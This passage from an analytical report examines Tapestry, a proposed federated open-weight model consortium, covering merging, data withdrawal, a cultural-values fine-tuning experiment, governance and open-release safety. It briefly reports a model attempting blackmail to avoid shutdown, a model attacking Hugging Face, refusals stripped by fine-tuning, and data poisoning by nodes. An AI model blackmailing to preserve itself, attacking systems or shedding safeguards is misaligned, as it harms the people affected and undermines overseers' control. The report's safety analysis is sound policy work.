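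Undoing an update also takes more than subtracting it. DiLoCo carries over 0.9 of the previous movement at each merge, so an update that first moves a weight by 1 unit moves it another 0.9 at the next merge, then 0.81, and eventually 10 units in all. The coordinator can calculate that total, but it cannot subtract the update's influence on the other nodes, which trained their later updates on a model that already contained it. Removing the update completely means returning to the version before it and repeating every later round.

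### Can a contributor withdraw?

Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models at a university in Abu Dhabi, told the Paris workshop that a government might later need to remove the influence of a particular corpus. He said developers must therefore be able to trace each version of a model back to its training data. With these records, the consortium could leave a former member's data out of future versions, but it could not change copies people had already downloaded.

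The AI Alliance promises participants a "right to exit". Once the weights are public, a member that leaves can only stop contributing and keep using the last version. LeCun likes open weights because nobody can take them back, but this also means that a contributor who regrets taking part cannot withdraw its contribution from the released model.

Contributors would have little control over how their data is used once the model is released. The project asks data owners to state which uses they permit, such as training, evaluation or generating synthetic data. But anyone who has the finished weights, including a competitor of the company that supplied the data, can use them to generate text. Under OpenMined's alternative, an AI system consults an archive when a user asks a question. This gives the archive's owner more control because the owner can refuse the next request.

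### Does local training change a model's values?

A country's control over its culture depends on whether it can change the values the shared model expresses after receiving it. Tapestry tested this using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two scales based on their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values.

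In *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, jneums (2026), the volunteer who ran the test, tried to move a small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, towards Egypt's position. The volunteer trained one copy further on Arabic Wikipedia articles about religion, law, family and ethics, and another on a similar amount of Arabic text about subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics. Comparing both with the original model separates the effect of cultural content from the effect of training on more Arabic. Each model then answered ten survey questions on matters such as abortion, national pride and trust. In most runs, the questions were in Arabic.

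The main results, on scales that run from about −1 to 1, were:

| Run | Version of the model | Shift towards Egypt after cultural training | Lead over the language-matched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Instruction-tuned | +0.003 | +0.080 |
| 7, average of four samples of articles | Instruction-tuned | −0.034 | +0.040 |
| 8 | Instruction-tuned | −0.021 | +0.108 |
| 9 | Instruction-tuned | +0.057 | +0.088 |
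| 10 | Base | +0.051 | +0.032 |
| 11, average of four samples of articles | Base | +0.039 | +0.051 |

Cultural content appeared to have a clear lead in run 5, but the lead vanished in run 6, when jneums fetched new articles. In run 8, one of the language-matched copies broke down during training and lost much of what it had learned, which inflated the lead. The last run is the most reliable, because it repeated the comparison on four samples of articles and the lead was three times the variation between them. It still failed the test jneums had set in advance, which required a shift of at least 0.05. The lead disappeared across the four samples on the instruction-tuned version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A country that wants to change a model's values would therefore probably do better to start from the base version, which hasn't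 had that training.

The experiment also tested behaviour through open-ended questions about what the model would do in various situations. A program matched each reply to the closest of several options. Cultural training did not shift these replies in run 5, but the base model's replies shifted slightly towards Egypt in run 10. Overall, the Alliance found in Milestone Zero that such training changed survey answers without significantly changing open-ended behaviour. This weakens LeCun's argument, since people ask assistants for advice far more often than they give them surveys. But it is weak evidence about what a well-funded country could achieve, because the training texts came to less than a million tokens and people from many countries write Arabic Wikipedia.

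Independent evidence also suggests that a model's language and nationality are weak predictors of its values. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Atari's research team found language models closest to Western views, and that translating the survey into Spanish left the results largely unchanged. *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. According to Tunguz's summary in *AI Worldviews*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave nearly the same answers, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model gave very different ones. A national model will therefore not automatically have its nation's values, but developers' choices can greatly change a model's survey answers.

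*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for LeCun's wish to put cultural material into the base model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly, and found that this text affected the models' own behaviour. They did not study culture, but their result suggests that early training can influence behaviour as well as survey answers.

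### Whose culture, and who decides?

If local training changes behaviour only slightly, a successful joint model could spread one set of defaults around the world. The Alliance replies that each participant sets the values of its own derivative and that these choices never affect the shared base. That protects members from each other's choices, but it doesn't settle whose values the base has. The same volunteer wrote a simulation to check whether cultures stay distinct when their models are repeatedly averaged, but had run it only on a toy model with placeholder text.

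Supporters think the present situation is worse. Discussing Tapestry, Caldeira, who attended the Paris workshop for the software company Red Hat, said that "we risk losing cultural diversity" because people don't realise that AI systems may not reflect their own culture (FutureCIO, 2026).

Governments may also represent their minorities poorly. *Sovereign by Design* discusses a biobank that Native American tribes govern themselves, and its author, Kimmich, asks who holds the right to govern data. Kimmich is not discussing LeCun's plan, but the question applies to it. Every Tapestry node must be able to train the whole model, which Ho speakers in eastern India could not afford to do. They would have to take part through a larger institution, perhaps one run by a government that has never given their language official status.

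Someone must also run the central node, which Wampler's design uses for training and coordination alongside the national nodes. Whoever sets the merge weights decides how much each country's contribution counts. Limiting each node's share could stop one rich member from dominating, but a country could get around the limit by joining as several nodes. BharatGen, for example, is a group of nine institutes, and if each joined separately, India could have nine times the limit. The consortium would have to make political decisions about the rules for who counts as a separate member.

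IBM co-founded the Alliance, which hosts the project, and employs both the Alliance's chairman, Annunziata, and Wampler, who co-leads the architecture. IBM also has a separate partnership, announced in September 2025, to promote BharatGen's models in India (IBM, 2025). This does not show that IBM controls the project, but members would have reason to want a board that could overrule the company.

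The planned host for the models is an American non-profit. Kaushik Bhatta, who works with the Alliance, told the New York meeting that institutions should own their infrastructure, partly because of the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. The Act could also cover Tapestry's core corpus if an American company stores it. The American government could also forbid the host to work with particular countries, much as it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June.

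Nguyen, the chief architect, calls the project's answer "anti-capture". He told the Paris workshop that participants must not have things "yanked" from them because somebody changed strategy, and that the architecture should guarantee this. It does so in one important way. The code is open and every node receives the full shared model, so unhappy members could leave together and continue elsewhere, though without the other members' future updates. Most of the other protections are still plans:

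| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Training data stays at the node | Worked in Milestone Zero |
| Open code that members can copy | Available now |
| Quality floor and limit on a node's influence | Prototype with a toy model |
| Secure aggregation, differential privacy and secure hardware | Task for a work group |
| Undoing individual updates | Proposal from the Paris workshop |
| Data-sharing framework | Early requirements, with a working version due in Milestone One |
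| Board of major contributors | Plan from the April launch |

The AI Alliance's *Tapestry Repo Guide* describes the prototype, and its *Work Groups* assigns the privacy techniques. The Alliance said at the launch that sovereignty would not depend on policy or goodwill. Wampler was more modest in Paris, arguing that technical safeguards are not enough and that the way the consortium operates must also prevent capture.

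### National models and private adaptation

A country can avoid these disputes by training its own model. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre did so with Apertus, released in 2025. They used only public data, so they had no private archives to protect, and they published the data along with the weights. Antoine Bosselut, who works on Apertus, told the Paris workshop that a coalition needs a clear reason to exist beyond producing another model.

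India has taken a more ambitious route, with BharatGen joining Tapestry while building its own models. If the consortium fails, BharatGen will still have something to use. It has secured 13,640 Nvidia H100 chips, Analytics India Magazine reports, and is developing methods that need less text, for Indian languages with little written material online. *From Proposals to Products*, a review of the national programme by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, counts the public launch of BharatGen's and other Indian models in February 2026 as the programme's first major milestone. BharatGen's use of American chips supports the headline of Shaastra's interview with Maya Sherman, "No country is fully sovereign in AI". The review and the interview discuss national AI, not LeCun's plan.

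For most countries, the cheapest option is to download an open-weight model and fine-tune it privately. They would have no say in how the base model was made, but no data or updates would leave the country, and they could keep the result secret. Private fine-tuning is also the safest way to use confidential records, and Tapestry allows it by letting members build sovereign derivatives of the joint model. Cautious members may therefore share their less sensitive material and keep their best data for their own derivatives. The joint model would then lack much of the private data that LeCun is counting on to beat closed models.

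## Is it safe to release such a model to everyone?

LeCun wants anyone to be able to download the finished model. Many people who worry about AI object to releasing powerful models this way, but they write about open-weight models in general, and no prominent safety critic seems to have discussed LeCun's consortium or Tapestry by name.

### The case against release

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has compared open-sourcing big models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at the American electronics chain Radio Shack. His reason, quoted in The Logic's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, is that bad actors can fine-tune the models for harmful purposes.

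Developers train a chatbot to refuse some requests, such as those for help breaking into a company's network. The refusals depend on the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or repair a safeguard that fails. A developer that releases the weights can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers, and it can't recall those copies.

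In *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, though he accepts that people may reasonably disagree about how capable a model must be before this matters. He was writing after an OpenAI model attacked the site Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company had permanently deactivated the model. The incident shows that closed models can be dangerous too, but no developer could have deactivated a model that thousands of people had downloaded. Two members of Congress then introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut their models down. The bill leaves out open-weight models, which Mowshowitz notes cannot have a kill switch.

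Mowshowitz also thinks LeCun's concern for freedom is a reason to withhold the model. If dangerous abilities spread to everyone, he expects governments to respond by watching everyone, which would leave people less free. This assumes a very serious disaster. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, considers a milder outcome, in which hackers do billions of dollars of damage and governments panic and ban open-weight AI. Even that would be bad for Tapestry, because the ban would apply to a careful consortium even if someone else had released the model the hackers used.

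### LeCun's reply

LeCun told the UN audience in June 2026 that the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes are "very widely overstated", according to the transcript Belshaw published. He compared limiting access to AI on security grounds with limiting the printing press in the 15th century. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, he added that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had both resisted printing, and that it is arrogant to think only a few people can be trusted to control AI. He also said that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those problems (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*).

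LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that a language model gives someone trying to build a weapon no real help beyond what a search engine and a library provide, and that getting instructions is the easy part. He said that 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked. The post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes this passage, and its author wishes Fridman had asked why his claim would stay true of later models.

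LeCun thinks the greater danger is that a few companies will control what everyone reads. He accuses Anthropic of lobbying to make open source effectively illegal. R&D World reports that Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, made a similar charge against leading labs in general at a panel in August 2026. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, replies that the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and no release until the developer has reduced the risks. This would not ban open models, but it could keep the most capable ones from being published if removable safeguards counted as a failure.

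LeCun argued most fully that AI can be safe in an interview with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* in Geneva in July 2025. He said that future systems would pursue objectives set by people, within guardrails they could not break, and that such a system was about as likely to harm people as the next jetliner you board is to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the world's most regulated industries, while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems already need testing and official approval, and that chatbots do not because the risk of major harm is small. According to Digital Watch, he admitted that designing the guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thinks it can be solved.

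This defence doesn't cover the model he is asking countries to build, because the guardrails are part of a type of AI that doesn't exist yet. Tapestry is training a language model, and he told Thompson that language models get their objective only from the user's prompt, which he called "a very weak specification". Anyone who downloads an openly released model could also remove its guardrails, and nobody would inspect the altered model, whereas an airline that removed the safety equipment from its aircraft would lose its licence.

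Thompson also asked for evidence that openness makes AI safer. LeCun pointed to the open-source software that runs the internet, where more people look for bugs and fix them faster. The comparison is weak, because programmers can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. And when someone improves a model's safeguards, an attacker can keep using the old version. LeCun also argued, more convincingly, that academics need models they can run and modify to study safety. Open weights have made many such studies possible.

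### Can AI reason and plan?

LeCun's confidence also comes from a low opinion of current AI. In December 2024 he told the UN Security Council that AI systems "cannot really reason or plan" and that nothing showed them to be a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. When Thompson put a similar argument to Hinton the day after the Geneva interview, Hinton replied that the models were improving in all those areas. Hinton was already worried by a model that had tried, without anyone training it to, to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025)).

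By June 2026 LeCun was making an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said models could invent new things, but only "a little bit". He may have to make another exception for planning, because the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face that summer could hardly have done so without planning.

The exception for coding also undermines LeCun's position on hacking. An attack on a test computer either works or fails, so a model can practise hacking with automatic feedback, just as it practises programming. His rocket-engine argument is still fairly persuasive for biology, where experiments are slow and need skilled hands. Alexander adds that most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and that the median attack by a non-state group in Wikipedia's list killed nobody. But people fear the rare attack that succeeds, and we can learn little about it from a median.

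### Tests of open-weight models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability with short tasks that each test one skill and with simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The current gap is somewhat longer on the simulated networks.

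AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that this shows the model can do so, but not how reliably. On ExploitBench, which grades how far a model gets from reaching a flaw in a program to running the attacker's own code, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the last stage in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison reached it in 20 on average.

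Those scores overstate the advantage of using a closed model for an attack. The institutes tested the American closed models with their safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

At least for hacking, laboratory tests are hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that such dangers are very widely overstated. But the tests do not show how much damage these models will do to networks that people are defending.

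### What a joint model would add

The extra risk from a new model depends on what people can already download. Tapestry plans to start with a small model, and a hacker would use Kimi K3 instead. If the consortium adapted an existing open-weight model, most of its dangerous abilities would already be public.

Private data could be an exception. If power companies trained the model on records of how their plants work, it might contain information about those plants that no other model has. The data meant to give the joint model its advantage could then also help an attacker.

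The answer changes if the model reaches the frontier. AI Alliance says Tapestry's goal is a system "more performant than any other". Open models currently take months to match the best closed ones, which gives companies time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have an equally strong model without restrictions. Releasing the world's best model openly would eliminate that time. Mowshowitz expects open models to match Anthropic's Mythos within a year. He thinks defenders must either fix enough vulnerabilities by then or live with the damage, because he sees no way to make open models safe.

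LeCun told Thompson that restrictions on open research only delay rivals, since ideas spread anyway. He was talking about competition with China, where a delay may not justify the restrictions. But for someone repairing a hospital's software, a six-month delay could be very valuable.

LeCun's plan adds the least risk if the joint model cannot compete with other open models. He cannot easily reply that those models are just as dangerous, because his argument for the project depends on the joint model being better.

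### Harmful contributions

Joint training also makes it harder to know what went into the model. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes data poisoning, in which someone changes the training data to alter the model's behaviour. It can happen before or after a developer acquires the data, and an insider can cause it by mislabelling some examples, on purpose or by mistake. A company that suspects poisoning can examine its data, but in a consortium only the node that owns the data can do so. Tapestry's prototype quality check might reject an update that makes the model worse overall, but it could miss one that changes the answers on only a few subjects.

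One of the more promising safeguards for open models is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In the study *Deep Ignorance*, the research lab EleutherAI and AISI trained models on data from which they had removed material related to bioweapons. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that this built in protection that was harder to tamper with, even in a model anyone can download, and did not noticeably reduce overall performance. Training a model to stop refusing does not give it knowledge it never had. Filtering probably works better on specialised facts than on hacking, which depends on general programming skill that no developer wants to remove. Filtering also cannot stop someone who has the missing documents from giving them to the model.

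Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder when a consortium trains the model. Every node would have to filter its own data, and nobody else could check the result. If 29 nodes removed dangerous biology and one research institute did not, the shared model could learn it from that institute's data. The members could all run the same filtering program and let an auditor inspect each site, but an archive that joined because nobody else would see its data might refuse the inspection.

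### Stopping or regulating the run

The AI Alliance presents it as a strength that Tapestry trains across institutions "with no single authority over the run". In Milestone Zero, training continued at one site when its partner disconnected. That is good engineering, but it could make training hard to stop if someone discovered halfway through that the model had a dangerous ability. The coordinator could stop merging updates, but several nodes could keep training together from the copies they already had. Governments would still have some power to stop them, because many likely members are universities and public bodies.

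Spreading the training out could also let a model escape rules that apply only to large clusters of chips. Suppose 30 universities each run 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed. Each university performs about 3 × 10^24 operations, and together they perform about 9 × 10^25. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The joint model would take about nine times that, though each university's share would be under a third of it. The Act would cover the joint model because it counts the operations for each model, but a rule that applied only to very large data centres would not.

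Regulators are unlikely to overlook Tapestry, because it publishes its code and names its partners. A secretive group using the same software would be more worrying, although the basic methods are already public.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must assess the risks of such a model before putting it on the market and keep monitoring them afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A consortium would have to decide which of its members, if any, is the developer.

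### Who could refuse the release?

LeCun told the Security Council that foundation models "must go through rigorous testing and red-teaming". Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. He did not say who should do the testing, or what should happen to a model that fails.

Tapestry partly addresses this question. According to the AI Alliance, one of its work groups is responsible for safety criteria and "release gates", and another for making sure that safeguards survive further training. The groups are provisional, and their published descriptions don't identify anyone who could refuse a release. None of the conditions for moving forward in the project's roadmap is a safety threshold, and none of the three workstreams in Milestone One is about dangerous abilities.

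In the architecture Nguyen presented in Paris, safety work can happen locally, along with cultural adaptation and deployment (AI Alliance). This makes sense for questions countries disagree on, such as how an assistant should discuss religion. But it does little to prevent misuse, because a safeguard in India's version has no effect on someone who downloads the shared base model.

The base model would need its own tests, and a decision not to publish it would be hard to enforce. Dozens of institutions would have copies before anyone decided whether to publish it. Each would also have the right to a derivative that it fully owns and could publish. To make such a decision enforceable, the members would have to agree before training began that it would bind them all and cover their derivatives.

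An agreement like that conflicts with Tapestry's principle that nobody should be able to take the model away from its contributors. The members could reduce the conflict by agreeing in advance on the tests and the failing scores, asking an outside body such as AISI to run the tests, and letting a failure block only public release, so that they could keep using the model themselves.

### Between open and closed

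At the August panel with Ng, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the choice between open and closed models an artificial binary. She pointed to nuclear physics, where scientists generally publish their findings but governments control the fissile material.

Some researchers hope to make open release safer by designing models that resist tampering or by erasing dangerous knowledge after training. Critics say these methods weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues it is far too early to dismiss them.

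Developers can also give outside researchers access to a model's inner workings without putting the weights online, as the researcher Neil Chowdhury has suggested. This would allow much of the safety research that LeCun defends. Mowshowitz prefers this approach to open release but warns against repeating the leak of the first Llama's weights, which happened after Meta gave researchers download links. A consortium that kept its weights among dozens of members would face the same danger, since the weights could leak from a single badly protected site.

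Countries could also train a model together and restrict access to it. Li, who spoke at the same Security Council meeting as LeCun, envisions a multilateral AI research institute that would pool resources across nations and set standards for responsible development. She did not say whether it should publish its models. Hinton wants international institutes to study how to make AI benevolent, and believes that even the United States and China could cooperate on that. He also recommends that companies synthesising biological sequences check that they are not making something dangerous, a precaution that would not restrict any model.

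Restricting the weights to members would still give them much of what LeCun wants for them. They would have the full model, could build their own versions and would not depend on an American company, but everyone else would depend on the members. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with LeCun at the UN event that open-source AI is the only way for countries like theirs to become more than consumers (Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*). None of these countries has an institution among Tapestry's listed partners.

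The consortium could compromise by giving each new model to its members first and publishing the weights once other open models had reached the same level. Publication would then add little risk, and outsiders might wait only months. But if other developers stopped publishing their models, as LeCun fears, outsiders might never get the weights.
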